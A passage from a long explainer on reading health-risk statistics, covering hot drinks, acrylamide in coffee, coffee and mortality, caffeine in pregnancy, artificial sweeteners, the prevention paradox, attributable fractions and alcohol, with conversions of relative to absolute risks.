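Papier, Gaitskell and colleagues (2026), in *Hot Drinks and Oesophageal Cancer*, have since tested the link between drink temperature and this cancer in 977,282 British adults. People who liked their tea or coffee "very hot" had 3.17 times the risk (2.49 to 4.03) of squamous cell cancer, one of the two main types, compared with people who liked it "warm". The study found no link between temperature and the other main type.

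That sounds as alarming as the 1981 result, and it is more likely to be real. People who preferred very hot drinks smoked no more than other people in one of the two cohorts and barely more in the other, and the link also held among people who had never smoked. But the cancer is rare. The study's 1,045 cases come to about 0.8 per 1,000 people over ten years. That average includes people who prefer hot and very hot drinks, so the ten-year risk is roughly 0.5 per 1,000 for people who prefer warm drinks and 1.5 per 1,000 for people who prefer very hot ones. The difference is one extra case per 1,000 people over ten years, and letting the drink cool for a few minutes would probably avoid most of it.

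### Acrylamide and the California warnings

The chemical acrylamide forms when coffee beans roast and when starchy foods such as potatoes cook at high temperatures. IARC classes it as "probably carcinogenic", mainly because it causes tumours in animals. In a two-year experiment that Keith Johnson and colleagues published in 1986, rats developed more tumours at doses between 0.5 and 2 mg per kg of body weight a day.

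People get far less from coffee. Experts for the coffee companies put the average at 1.9 micrograms a day, according to Holland & Hart's *California Court Does Not Side with Coffee*. For a 70 kg adult that is about 0.03 micrograms per kg, so the rats' doses were roughly 20,000 to 70,000 times higher. Heavy drinkers get several times the average, but still far less than the rats did.

California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn customers about chemicals that can cause cancer. OEHHA, the state agency that runs the law, sets thresholds for these chemicals at the dose it calculates would cause one extra cancer in 100,000 people exposed for life (OEHHA, 2005). The threshold for acrylamide is 0.2 micrograms a day (OEHHA, *Maximum Allowable Dose Level*).

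The average coffee drinker is about ten times over the threshold. If the risk is proportional to the dose, that means about one extra cancer per 10,000 people over a lifetime, on top of the more than 4,000 who would get cancer anyway. No cohort study could detect an increase that small, so the studies of coffee drinkers can't rule it out.

In 2010 a non-profit group, the Council for Education and Research on Toxics, sued coffee sellers for giving no warning. There were eventually about 90 defendants, including Starbucks. Judge Elihu Berle ruled against them in March 2018 and confirmed the ruling in May (Insurance Journal, 2018). The law put the burden of proof on the sellers, so the ruling was not a finding that coffee causes cancer, though people could easily take it as one. According to National Law Review, the sellers had failed to prove, among other things, that public health justified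 a higher limit for coffee and what that limit should be.

OEHHA proposed an exemption within weeks. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* said that a very large number of human studies had not shown that coffee causes cancer, that coffee drinkers had less cancer of the liver and womb lining, and that coffee also contains substances that may prevent cancer. The exemption took effect on 1 October 2019 (OEHHA, *Notice of Adoption*, 2019) and covers only chemicals that roasting and brewing create.

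The Council asked about acrylamide, which coffee contains above the state's threshold, while the agency asked about coffee as a whole. The agency's question is the better one for someone deciding whether to have a cup, because anyone who drinks coffee consumes the acrylamide along with everything else in it. The US Food and Drug Administration had taken a similar view in 2018, when it commented that warnings on coffee "would be more likely to mislead consumers than to inform them", as quoted by Perkins Coie.

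Because of the exemption, Berle ruled for the coffee companies in August 2020, according to *MoFo Wins Summary Judgment for Coffee Industry in Prop 65 Litigation* by Morrison Foerster, the law firm that represented them. An appeal court agreed. In May 2025 a federal judge barred the state from requiring acrylamide warnings on any food, Legal Newsline reports.

### Do coffee drinkers live longer?

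In 2017 Robin Poole and colleagues published an umbrella review of 201 meta-analyses on 67 health outcomes. People who drank three cups of coffee a day had a death rate 17% lower than people who drank none. Drinking more was associated with a smaller benefit, according to *Beverages*, a review for the Nordic dietary guidelines.

Newer studies have broadly similar results. *Coffee and tea consumption and cardiovascular disease and all-cause and cause-specific mortality*, a 2025 meta-analysis of people with diabetes, gives a hazard ratio of 0.96 for each daily cup, which compounds to 0.88 for three. Two other 2025 studies both used data from one American health survey. Fang Fang Zhang and colleagues at Tufts University reported a 14% lower death rate among people who drank their coffee black or with little sugar and saturated fat, but no clear difference among people who added a lot. A team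 at Tulane University found a 16% lower death rate among people who drank coffee mainly in the morning, but no significant difference among people who drank it all day.

The rule for converting a hazard ratio (HR) into lost life, ln(HR) ÷ 0.095, also works for gains. The last column shows each gain multiplied by one third, the same rough starting probability of a causal effect used for paracetamol.

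| Hazard ratio | Life gained if coffee is the cause | Weighted by one third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 5 months | 2 months |
| 0.90 | 1.1 years | 4 months |
| 0.83 | 2.0 years | 8 months |

A ratio of 0.9 for coffee corresponds to gaining about half an hour of life a day, as much as Mike lost to his lunchtime burger. Someone who believes the burger estimate but doubts the coffee estimate, or the reverse, should have a good reason.

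One reason for doubt is that ill people give up coffee. Zhou and colleagues' study had 381,928 women who had never smoked, and it left out the 13% who had changed their diet because of illness in the previous five years. Most cohort studies can't do this as thoroughly. Suppose that 20% of non-drinkers and 10% of drinkers have an illness that doubles their death rate. Even if coffee had no effect, the drinkers' hazard ratio would be about 0.92, or 0.86 if the illness tripled the death rate.

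Patients giving up coffee probably misled people in 1981 too. The controls then included patients who had given it up, so coffee looked dangerous. In a cohort study, such patients are among the non-drinkers who die early, so coffee looks protective.

Income, sleep and blood pressure can also differ between drinkers and non-drinkers, and the patterns in the 2025 studies are consistent with habits explaining part of the benefit. People who drink one black coffee at breakfast may live more carefully than people who drink sweet coffee until bedtime, though sugar and lost sleep could also cancel out a real benefit. In 2018 Erikka Loftfield and colleagues found similarly low death rates among decaf drinkers in UK Biobank, so if the benefit is real, caffeine probably doesn't explain all of it.

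The best argument on the other side is that any smoking researchers failed to adjust for would hide a benefit of coffee, because heavy coffee drinkers smoke more, which should raise their death rate. If smokers die at 2.2 times the rate of nonsmokers, the smoking rates of 26% and 11% above would make heavy drinkers' death rate 16% higher before any effect of coffee.

### Genes and trials

Some people inherit gene variants that make them drink slightly more coffee. Comparing people with and without these variants, a method called *Mendelian randomisation*, avoids much of the confounding because illness and income can't change a person's genes. Ask Tybjærg Nordestgaard and Børge Nordestgaard applied this method to about 100,000 Danes in 2016. Coffee drinkers had lower death rates, but people with the coffee-drinking variants did not.

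That is weak evidence against a large benefit. The variants change coffee intake only a little, and some speed up the breakdown of caffeine, so people who have them may drink more coffee without having more caffeine in their blood.

Trials have mostly measured outcomes other than death. Observational studies disagree about whether coffee drinkers are less likely to get fatty liver disease, though among people who have it, coffee drinkers have less liver scarring. *Coffee’s Impact on Health and Well-Being*, a 2025 review, reports that randomised trials found no overall fall in liver enzymes, high levels of which are a sign of liver damage.

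Doctors have long told people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to avoid coffee. *Caffeinated Coffee Consumption or Abstinence to Reduce Atrial Fibrillation* describes a trial of this advice by Christopher Wong and colleagues. They recruited 200 coffee drinkers at five hospitals in the US, Canada and Australia who were about to have an electric shock to restore a normal heart rhythm. They assigned half to drink at least one cup a day for six months and half to avoid coffee and caffeine. The irregular rhythm came back in 47% of the coffee group and 64% of the abstainers, with a hazard ratio of 0.61 (0.42 to 0.89), according to CTSNet, a website for heart surgeons.

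CTSNet calls this a 39% lower risk, but that figure comes from the hazard ratio, which differs substantially from the relative risk when recurrence is this common. The relative risk is 47 ÷ 64, or 0.73, a reduction of 27%. The absolute reduction is 17 recurrences per 100 patients, so about six people would have to keep drinking coffee for six months to prevent one recurrence. The confidence interval for the absolute reduction runs from about 4 to 29 per 100.

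Everyone in the trial knew which group they were in, which could have biased the result in either direction. Only 69% of the abstainers avoided coffee completely, CRTonline reports, which would normally make a real effect look smaller. The trial is good evidence that these patients needn't give up a daily cup, but it didn't study whether coffee helps people live longer. Nobody in either group died, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Does Eliminating Coffee Avoid Fibrillation?* (2025).

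### Pregnancy

None of these figures apply to pregnant women, because the outcomes that matter in pregnancy are different and far more common than pancreatic cancer. The 2017 umbrella review by Poole and colleagues is mostly favourable to coffee, but *Mendelian Randomization Studies of Coffee and Caffeine Consumption* notes that it also found a high caffeine intake to be probably harmful in pregnancy. The review gave odds ratios of 1.31 for low birth weight and 1.46 for pregnancy loss, comparing high intake with low or none.

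About 7 in 100 British babies have a low birth weight, and about 1 in 8 known pregnancies ends in miscarriage. Converting to absolute risks through the odds gives these results.

| Outcome | Baseline | Risk with high intake | Extra cases per 100 pregnancies (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low birth weight | 7% | 9% | 2 (0.2 to 4) |
| Pregnancy loss | 12.5% | 17.3% | 5 (0.6 to 10) |

The ratio of 1.46 means more than three times as many extra cases as the ratio of 2.7 for pancreatic cancer would have meant, and they occur within nine months instead of over a lifetime.

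Coffee drinking could be associated with miscarriage without causing it. Healthy pregnancies tend to cause more nausea, which puts women off coffee, so a woman who still enjoys several cups a day may be more likely to have a pregnancy that was already failing. In a 2007 trial, Bodil Hammer Bech and colleagues gave about 1,200 Danish women either ordinary or decaffeinated instant coffee in the second half of pregnancy to test the effect on birth weight. The babies' average weights differed by 16 g, which chance could easily explain. The trial began too late in pregnancy to test whether coffee causes miscarriage.

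If there is a one in three chance that the link with pregnancy loss is causal, the expected harm is still about 16 extra losses per 1,000 pregnancies. Britain's National Health Service advises pregnant women to limit caffeine to 200 mg a day, about two mugs of instant coffee and half the amount reviewers consider safe for other healthy adults. Cutting down is easy to justify even on doubtful evidence because it doesn't endanger the child, whereas leaving a high fever untreated can.

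## How large are the claimed risks of artificial sweeteners?

Aspartame, sucralose and similar sweeteners are hundreds of times sweeter than sugar, so a can of diet drink needs only a fraction of a gram. Researchers have linked them to cancer, type 2 diabetes and faster mental decline, and to the small rise in cardiovascular disease in the French cohort. As with coffee, people who consume sweeteners differ from people who don't, and here the difference is often why they use sweeteners. Many people switch to diet drinks because they are worried about their weight or blood sugar.

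### Four extra cancers per 1,000 people

The best-known cancer figures come from the same French cohort, NutriNet-Santé. In *Artificial sweeteners and cancer risk* (2022), Debras, Chazelas and colleagues followed 102,865 adults with no history of cancer for a median of 7.8 years. They estimated sweetener intake from repeated diet records, as in the cardiovascular study. Doctors on the team checked participants' reported cancers against medical records, and the team searched national insurance and death records for unreported cases. They counted 3,358 first cancers.

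Higher consumers had a hazard ratio of 1.13 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.25) compared with non-consumers. For aspartame alone, the hazard ratio was 1.15 (1.03 to 1.28). The team adjusted for age, sex, education, exercise, smoking, weight, height, weight gain during the study, diabetes, family history of cancer and many dietary habits.

Of the 64,892 non-consumers, 2,013 got cancer, or 31 per 1,000. A 13% increase would be about 4 extra cases per 1,000 people over roughly eight years, if sweeteners cause the whole difference. The confidence interval runs from about 1 to 8 extra cases per 1,000. At 4 per 1,000, there would be one extra cancer for about every 250 higher consumers over the eight years.

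That number is small partly because the participants were only 42 on average. The lifetime risk of any cancer is over 40%, so if the ratio held for life, it would mean about 4 extra cases per 100 people, ten times as many. So the absolute increase would not be trivial if the effect were real.

The lower end of the interval, 1.03, is very close to no effect. A third of the higher consumers were on a weight-loss diet early in the study, compared with 12% of non-consumers. Suppose some unmeasured trait were spread between the groups in the same proportions. It would have to raise the cancer rate by only 15% to bring the lower end down to 1, and by 68% to explain the whole 13%. (The team did adjust for dieting itself in a further check, and the results were similar.)

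### The same ratio at a tenth of the dose

The team also split the consumers into two groups at about 18 mg of sweetener a day, which allows a comparison between low and high intake.

| Group | Average intake a day | Cancers per 1,000 people | Hazard ratio, adjusted for age and sex | Hazard ratio, fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-consumers | 0 mg | 31.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower consumers | 7.6 mg | 39.2 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
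| Higher consumers | 79 mg | 31.7 | 1.19 | 1.13 |

Higher consumers averaged 79 mg of sweetener a day and lower consumers 7.6 mg, but both groups had the same increase in risk. A can of diet cola has about 140 mg, according to a review of diabetes studies, *Effects of the Non-Nutritive Sweeteners on Glucose Metabolism and Appetite Regulating Hormones*, so the lower consumers averaged the equivalent of fewer than two cans a month and the higher consumers about 17. If each extra milligram multiplied risk by the same factor, and 79 mg a day gave a relative risk of 1.13, then 7.6 mg should give 1.01.

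Debras and colleagues reported a statistically significant trend across the three groups, but almost all of it comes from the difference between people who consumed no sweetener and people who consumed some. That makes it weak evidence that more sweetener means more cancer. A harmful substance's effect can level off at a tiny dose, but this is unusual. It seems more likely that people who ever choose sweetened products differ from people who never do in other ways that affect their cancer risk.

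Almost the same proportion of higher consumers and non-consumers got cancer, so the 13% increase in risk appears only after adjustment. Adjusting is right here because the higher consumers were two and a half years younger on average, but it makes the result depend on the statistical model.

Other cohorts mostly don't show the increase. *Artificially Sweetened Beverage Consumption and Cancer Risk* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) pooled 17 of them and found a relative risk of 1.03 (0.96 to 1.11) for the people who drank the most diet drinks. At the French baseline, that is about one extra case per 1,000 people (from one fewer to three more). The French team replies that drinks are a poor measure of total sweetener intake, and they had found no link with diet drinks in their own cohort either. But drinks supplied 53% of the sweetener in that cohort, so a real effect of the size they report should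 show up at least faintly in studies of drinks.

### Liver cancer

The French team had too few cases to study liver cancer, the disease that led to aspartame's "possibly carcinogenic" label. IARC's full report, *Aspartame* (2024), gives the figures from the three studies of diet drinks that the experts relied on.

The European study, of 424,123 people, found 6% more liver cancer for each can of diet drink a week (interval 3% to 9%), which compounds to 50% for a can a day. Over about 11 years, 151 people in the study got this cancer, or 36 per 100,000. A 50% increase would add 18 cases per 100,000 people over the same period. Few participants drank as much as a can a day, so the 50% figure extrapolates beyond most of the data.

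An American team combined two cohorts with 553,874 people and 1,060 liver cancers and found no link in people without diabetes. In people with diabetes, each daily serving was associated with 13% more liver cancer during the first 12 years (2% to 25%) and 18% less after that (from 36% less to 5% more). Averaging the two periods gives a ratio of about 1.08, with a rough interval of 0.98 to 1.19.

The largest study, also American, followed 934,777 people for a median of 28 years, during which 2,722 died of liver cancer. Each daily artificially sweetened drink was associated with 2% fewer of these deaths, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Among people who had never smoked, men who had two or more drinks a day had 44% more deaths, but adjusting for weight reduced this to 21%, which could be due to chance. Women who had never smoked and drank that much had 24% fewer deaths.

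| Study and group | Ratio for one diet drink a day | Cases per 100,000 people in the study | Extra cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European, everyone | 1.50 | 36 in 11 years | 18 |
| American pooled, with diabetes | 1.13 | about 285 in 12 years | 37 |
| American pooled, without diabetes | 1.01 | about 118 in 12 years | 1 |
| American, deaths | 0.98 | 291 in 28 years | 6 fewer |

(The two pooled rows assume that one participant in ten had diabetes.)

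In the French study, a 13% increase in all cancers came to about 400 extra cases per 100,000 people. A 50% increase in liver cancer comes to 18 per 100,000, because the disease is rare. That estimate is doubtful because none of the three studies could account for infection with hepatitis B or C, which causes much of the world's liver cancer. The largest study would also tend to miss a real effect, because participants described their diet in 1982, a year before American regulators approved aspartame for drinks.

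The same study found a stronger result for pancreatic cancer, which got much less attention. After adjustment for weight, deaths from it were 11% more common (2% to 20%) among people who had two or more diet drinks a day. The study recorded 9,196 deaths from pancreatic cancer, so this is about 110 extra deaths per 100,000 people over 28 years, more than any of the liver figures. However, the European cohort found no clear link, and the experts judged the evidence on cancers other than liver cancer inadequate.

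*A Systematic Review of Nonsugar Sweeteners and Cancer Epidemiology Studies* also reports a lack of high-quality evidence across the field. It quotes earlier reviewers who found a possible link between saccharin and bladder cancer in case-control studies but rated their certainty in it as very low.

### Type 2 diabetes

Of the claimed risks, diabetes would account for the most cases. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The longitudinal association between artificial sweetener intake and the risk*, pooled six cohorts with 721,003 adults and found a 31% higher rate of type 2 diabetes in people with the highest sweetener intake than in those with little or none (hazard ratio 1.31, interval 1.16 to 1.49).

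The pooled data showed 5.28 new cases per 1,000 person-years, a ten-year risk of about 51 per 1,000. Multiplying the rate by 1.31 raises the ten-year risk to 67 per 1,000, which is about 15 extra cases per 1,000 people, with an interval of 8 to 24. The same 31% increase applied to liver cancer in the European cohort would add about 0.1 per 1,000.

The team rated the certainty of the evidence as low, and the six studies disagreed widely, with ratios from 1.11 to 1.69. The interval of 1.16 to 1.49 is for the average across studies. The *prediction interval*, the range where a new study's result would probably fall, is 0.97 to 1.78. That means anywhere from 1 or 2 fewer cases to 38 more per 1,000 people over ten years.

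Several of the numbers in the average also look wrong. Lu and colleagues use a ratio of 1.36 for an American study called MESA. That matches the study's result for metabolic syndrome, a cluster of risk factors, but its result for diabetes was 1.38. They list 2,037 cases among 36,173 people for a Japanese study by Sakurai, but that study followed 2,037 factory employees, 170 of whom developed diabetes. They also include one group of American men twice, once on its own and once within a larger study.

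Using the figures from the earlier review of diabetes studies and dropping the duplicate gives a pooled ratio of about 1.36, with an interval of 1.08 to 1.71. The average barely changes, so the mistakes don't explain the 31% increase, but they make it harder to trust. More than half of the cases came from one large American analysis with a ratio of 1.11. When results disagree, the pooling method gives small studies nearly as much weight as large ones, and the small studies mostly had higher ratios. A ratio of 1.11 would mean 5 or 6 extra cases per 1,000 rather than 15.

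### Who switches to diet drinks

At least part of the 31% is probably reverse causation, as with exercise and dementia, because type 2 diabetes develops over years. People who gain weight or learn that their blood sugar is high are often told to cut down on sugar. Many of them switch to diet drinks, and many would later get diabetes whatever they drank.

Suppose that 20% of heavy consumers and 10% of other people start a study with raised blood sugar, and that raised blood sugar multiplies the rate of diabetes by five. Even if sweeteners had no effect, heavy consumers would develop diabetes at 1.8 times the rate of people with normal blood sugar, and the others at 1.4 times that rate. The study would then show a relative risk of 1.8 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.29.

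Excluding people who already have diabetes isn't enough to rule out reverse causation, because it leaves in people who are a year or two away from a diagnosis. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that people at high risk may choose sweeteners, but they write that "no direct reverse causation exists" in their data, because every study made this exclusion.

We can see part of the problem by comparing each cohort's result before and after adjustment for body weight. The table shows figures for the people who drank the most diet drinks, as collected in *Effects of the Non-Nutritive Sweeteners on Glucose Metabolism and Appetite Regulating Hormones*.

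| Cohort | Before adjustment | Adjusted for other habits | Also adjusted for body weight or fat |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nurses | 1.59 | 1.35 | 1.01 |
| American male health professionals | 1.91 | 1.40 | 1.09 |
| Eight European countries | 1.93 | 1.88 | 1.13 |
| Norfolk, England | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| American adults (MESA) | 1.63 | 1.67 | 1.38 |
| French teachers | 3.50 | 2.21 | 1.68 |
| Japanese factory employees | 1.99 | 1.82 | 1.70 |

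In the European study, adjustment reduces the increase from about 45 extra cases per 1,000 people over ten years to 6 or 7, assuming the pooled baseline risk. In four of the seven cohorts, the remaining increase is small enough to be due to chance.

As with processed meat, adjusting for weight could remove part of a real effect if sweeteners caused diabetes by making people heavier. The trials described below suggest that they don't, so the right-hand column is probably the fairest estimate. It may still be too high, because a single weight measurement doesn't show whether someone has been gaining weight or has had a warning from a doctor. With the European ratio of 1.13 and a one in three chance that the link is causal, the expected harm is about 2 extra cases of diabetes per 1,000 people over ten years.

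### A misreported effect on the brain

In September 2025 the journal *Neurology* published a study of sweeteners and mental decline in Brazilian public servants. Claudia Suemoto of the University of São Paulo and colleagues gave about 12,800 participants a diet questionnaire and tested their memory and thinking over eight years. The third who consumed the most sweetener declined 62% faster than the third who consumed the least. The American Academy of Neurology, which publishes the journal, said this was equivalent to about 1.6 years of ageing.

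The 62% and 1.6-year figures are inconsistent. Someone who declines 62% faster for eight years loses what other people lose in 13, which is five extra years of ageing. The 1.6 looks like the ratio of the two rates, 1.62, expressed in years, and the middle group's figures, 35% faster and 1.3 years, follow the same pattern. If so, the 1.6 means 1.6 years of decline for each year that passes, and a reader who took it as the total over the study would underestimate the extra ageing about threefold.

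The participants were about 52 on average, an age at which most people's cognition declines very slowly, so a 62% faster decline may also be a very small difference. To judge its size, a reader needs to know the change in test scores and how it compares with the usual differences between people.

Reviewers found other arithmetical mistakes in the paper and the journal published a correction. Writing in ScienceAlert's *Are Artificial Sweeteners Really Worse For Your Brain Than Sugar?* (2026), the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz says that errors remain even so, including a wrong confidence interval in the abstract. He has several objections to the study itself:

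- The researchers asked about diet once, at the start, so they couldn't know whether people changed what they ate during the eight years.
- The sweeteners are very different molecules, and one is a rare sugar. It would be surprising if they all harmed the brain in the same way.
- People with diabetes or heart disease, which can damage the brain, may have been more likely to use sweeteners already.
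- When the researchers included everyone in the original cohort, they found no relationship. That analysis was in the supplementary appendix.

The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because there are good reasons to exclude people with Parkinson's disease or implausible diet records. But a result that depends on who is excluded is fragile. News outlets were still covering the study in July 2026, so many more people will have read about the 62% than about the correction.

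### Compared with what?

The ratios above mostly compare people who consume sweeteners with people who don't. Someone choosing a drink needs to compare it with what they would drink instead. For many people that is the same drink with sugar, which has risks of its own.

*Consumption of sugar sweetened beverages, artificially sweetened beverages, and fruit juice* (Imamura, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015) pooled cohort studies of all three kinds of drink and diabetes. Before adjustment for body fat, each daily serving was associated with 25% more diabetes for diet drinks and 18% more for sugary ones. After adjustment, the figures were 8% and 13%. From a ten-year baseline of 51 cases per 1,000 people, the adjusted increases amount to about 4 extra cases per 1,000 for diet drinks and 6 or 7 for sugary ones.

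By those figures, switching from a daily sugary drink to a diet one would prevent 2 or 3 cases of diabetes per 1,000 people over ten years, and switching to water would prevent 6 or 7. If the link with diet drinks is due to reverse causation, both switches would prevent 6 or 7. Switching from sugary to diet drinks therefore probably lowers the risk of diabetes in either case, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

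The Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of women past menopause, found similar results. esanum's *Sugary drinks increase the risk of type 2 diabetes* reports that 4,675 of the 64,850 women, or 72 per 1,000, developed diabetes in 8.4 years. Having at least two sugary drinks a day was associated with 43% more diabetes, and heavy use of diet drinks with about 20% more, or roughly 29 and 14 extra cases per 1,000 women.

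A *substitution analysis* directly estimates the effect of swapping one drink for another. Researchers hold the total number of drinks constant in a statistical model and compare people who have more of one kind with people who have more of another. *Prospective associations and population impact of sweet beverage intake* (O'Connor, Imamura and colleagues, 2015) used this method with food diaries from 25,639 adults in Norfolk. Replacing one daily serving of a sugary soft drink or sweetened milk drink with water, or with unsweetened tea or coffee, was associated with 14% to 25% less diabetes. Replacing it with a diet drink made no significant difference after adjustment for weight and calories. But these swaps are hypothetical, and people who choose diet drinks may already be at higher risk.

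Debras and colleagues detected no difference in cancer risk between people who had a lot of sweetener and less than 100 g of sugar a day and people who had no sweetener and more than 100 g of sugar. In an earlier analysis of the same cohort, the quarter who ate the most sugar had 17% more cancer than the quarter who ate the least, so a headline about sweeteners and cancer is little reason to go back to sugar.

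Trials avoid reverse causation because the researchers decide who gets the sweetener. The review of diabetes studies found 28 trials, most testing a single dose. In one of the longest, people with diabetes took capsules for 18 weeks. Those who got 2.7 g of aspartame a day, more than 30 times what the French higher consumers averaged, had the same blood sugar as those who got corn starch. In another trial, 128 people with type 2 diabetes took 667 mg of sucralose or a placebo every day for 13 weeks, again with no difference. A few small trials did find harm. In one, blood sugar rose in four of seven people after a week of saccharin. None of these trials lasted long enough to show whether healthy people develop diabetes.

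Trials of body weight are longer, and their results depend on the comparison. In 2012 Janne de Ruyter and colleagues gave 641 Dutch children a daily can of either a sugary or a sugar-free drink for 18 months, without telling them which. The sugar-free group gained about 1 kg less. Results are mixed when diet drinks are compared with water. John Peters and colleagues (2016) had 303 American adults on a weight-loss programme drink either diet drinks or water. After a year, the diet-drink group had lost 6.2 kg and the water group had lost 2.5 kg. In a British trial of the same design, with 493 people, the gap was smaller, with losses of 7.5 kg in the diet-drink group and 6.1 kg in the water group. The American Beverage Association paid for both trials. In a shorter Iranian trial, women who replaced diet drinks with water after lunch lost about 1 kg more than women who kept drinking them.

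Water and diet drinks therefore have similar effects, with a small and disputed difference in body weight, and both are better than sugary drinks. Someone who drinks a sugary cola every day can reasonably switch to the diet version before the cancer question is settled. The trials give no good reason for someone who already drinks water to switch, and there is little benefit to offset even a doubtful risk of 2 extra cases of diabetes per 1,000 people.

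## When does a small individual risk still matter?

An extra risk of two cases of diabetes per 1,000 people over ten years is not much of a worry for one person who likes diet cola. But if 10 million people in a country drink it every day, the same risk comes to 20,000 extra cases over ten years. A government writing a food law can reasonably focus on that total, even if a person choosing a drink reasonably focuses on their own risk.

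### Many people at low risk

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the classic case for taking small risks seriously. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), he used the example of Down's syndrome, which is more common in the babies of older mothers. The table applies his rates to 100,000 births.

| Mother's age | Risk per 1,000 births | Births | Babies with the syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|
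| Under 30 | 0.7 | 78,000 | 55 |
| 30–34 | 1.3 | 16,000 | 21 |
| 35–39 | 3.7 | 5,000 | 19 |
| 40–44 | 13.1 | 950 | 12 |
| 45 and over | 34.6 | 50 | 2 |

A mother aged 45 or over is about 50 times as likely as a mother under 30 to have a baby with Down's syndrome. Yet half of the babies with the syndrome have mothers under 30, because far more mothers are in that age group. A screening test offered only to mothers over 40 would miss 87% of cases.

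Heart attacks follow a similar pattern. In one British study, the 15% of men with known risk factors had a 7% chance of a heart attack within five years, against 4% for all the men. They had 32% of the heart attacks, so more than two-thirds happened to men doctors wouldn't have picked out as high-risk. Rose calculated from American data that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would prevent about 30% of the deaths caused by raised blood pressure.

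A preventive measure can bring large benefits to a population while offering little to each person who takes part. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called this drawback the *prevention paradox*.

The low-risk majority doesn't always produce most of the harm, though. The U.S. Surgeon General's *Alcohol and Cancer Risk* (2025) estimates that alcohol causes about 20,000 cancer deaths a year in the United States. About 83% of them occur in people who drink more than the limits recommended at the time, two drinks a day for men and one for women.

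### What share of cases does an exposure cause?

The *population attributable fraction* is the share of all cases in a population that would not occur without the exposure, if the association is causal. It follows from the earlier formula for the risk in unexposed people, U = A / (1 + p(RR − 1)), where A is the average risk, p is the share of people exposed and RR is the relative risk. The exposure adds A − U to the average risk, and dividing that by A gives

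**attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)).**

If a quarter of people eat processed meat daily and this multiplies their risk of bowel cancer by 1.18, then p(RR − 1) is 0.25 × 0.18, or 0.045, and the attributable fraction is 0.045 ÷ 1.045, or 4.3%. If 15% of men smoke and smoking multiplies their risk of lung cancer by 20, then p(RR − 1) is 0.15 × 19, or 2.85, and the attributable fraction is 2.85 ÷ 3.85, or 74%.

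This share is easy to confuse with a relative increase. In his post on meat, Slate Star Codex's Scott Alexander quotes the claim that "21% of bowel cancers are caused by meat". Later in the post, the claim appears as a "21% increase in bowel cancers". The table shows how much the two claims differ.

| Share of people exposed | Share of cases caused, if the exposure raises risk by 21% | Increase in risk needed to cause 21% of cases |
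|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 266% |
| 50% | 10% | 53% |
| 100% | 17% | 27% |

The share of cases an exposure causes is always smaller than the percentage by which it raises risk. An exposure that raises risk by 18% can't cause more than about 15% of cases, even if everyone is exposed, so the 21% must reflect other meat, larger amounts or a stronger effect.

The same check raises a question about the Surgeon General's figures for breast cancer. The advisory attributes 16.4% of American cases to alcohol, which would require the average woman's risk to be about 20% higher than if nobody drank. But it reports a 10% increase for women who have up to about one drink a day and 32% for those who have more than two. Non-drinkers bring the average down, so 16.4% looks high. Perhaps the estimate relies on studies that found larger effects, or researchers scaled up the drinking that people reported.

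The shares of cases attributed to different causes can also add up to more than 100%. Alcohol dissolves tobacco smoke and makes it easier for the body to absorb, so some throat cancers would not occur without both. Researchers would count those cases under both smoking and drinking.

### Deaths from meat, alcohol and tobacco

Researchers estimate worldwide deaths from an exposure by multiplying the attributable fraction for each disease by the number of people who die of it, as *Alcohol-attributable cancer mortality in the United States, 1990–2023* explains. The best-known estimates come from the Global Burden of Disease project, run by the same Seattle institute that gives food risks their star ratings.

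| Exposure | Deaths a year | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Processed meat | nearly 300,000 (2021) | 130,000 to 841,000 |
| Alcohol | 2.6 million (2019) | 2.8 million (2016) |
| Smoking | 6.2 million | 5.7 million to 7.7 million |

The figure for processed meat comes from Think Global Health, and *Global burden and trends of high alcohol use-related injuries* gives the figure of 2.6 million deaths for alcohol. Smoking therefore causes about 20 times as many deaths as processed meat, and alcohol about nine times as many. In 2015 the World Health Organization cited 34,000 deaths a year from processed meat, but that figure covers only cancer. Most of the additional deaths in Think Global Health's figure are from heart disease and diabetes, for which the evidence is weaker.

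The other estimates for meat and smoking come from *Instability of Global Burden of Disease Estimates of Deaths and Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* (Zavalis, Pezzullo and Ioannidis, 2026), which compared eight versions of the project's results. The estimates for red meat were the least stable, ranging from 25,000 to 896,000 deaths a year. Diets can't have changed that much in 13 years, and estimates for the same year also changed when the project revised its methods. The smoking estimate is much steadier, and in every version it is far higher than the estimate for processed meat.

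### "No safe level" of alcohol

In August 2018 newspapers around the world reported that no level of drinking is safe. Their source was another Global Burden of Disease paper, *Alcohol use and burden for 195 countries and territories, 1990–2016* (2018). It pooled 592 studies to estimate how the risk of 23 health problems changes with the amount people drink, counting 10 g of pure alcohol as one drink. It then averaged the 23 risk curves, giving more weight to the problems that cause the greatest loss of healthy life worldwide.

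For heart disease the curve was J-shaped. Men who had just under one drink a day had 0.86 times the risk of non-drinkers, and women 0.82 times. The risks of cancer, injury and tuberculosis rose from the first drink and cancelled out this benefit, so the lowest point of the average curve was at zero. The uncertainty interval ran from 0 to 0.8 drinks a day, which nearly includes a daily drink. (The abstract gives it in drinks per week, apparently by mistake.)

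The paper reported relative risks but not absolute ones, which breached The Lancet's own guidelines, according to The Independent. The journal's press release did include absolute figures for people aged 15 to 95.

| Drinks a day | People per 100,000 who develop one of the 23 problems in a year | Extra cases per 100,000 | Drinkers per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 914 | – | – |
| 1 | 918 | 4 | 25,000 |
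| 2 | 977 | 63 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,252 | 338 | 300 |

David Spiegelhalter pointed out that 25,000 people would have to have a drink every day for a year, about 400,000 bottles of gin in total, for one extra health problem to occur. He thought the lack of a "safe" level was no argument for abstaining, given the pleasure people presumably get from moderate drinking. In a comparison quoted by Medical Brief, he noted that there is "no safe level of driving", but governments don't tell people not to drive.

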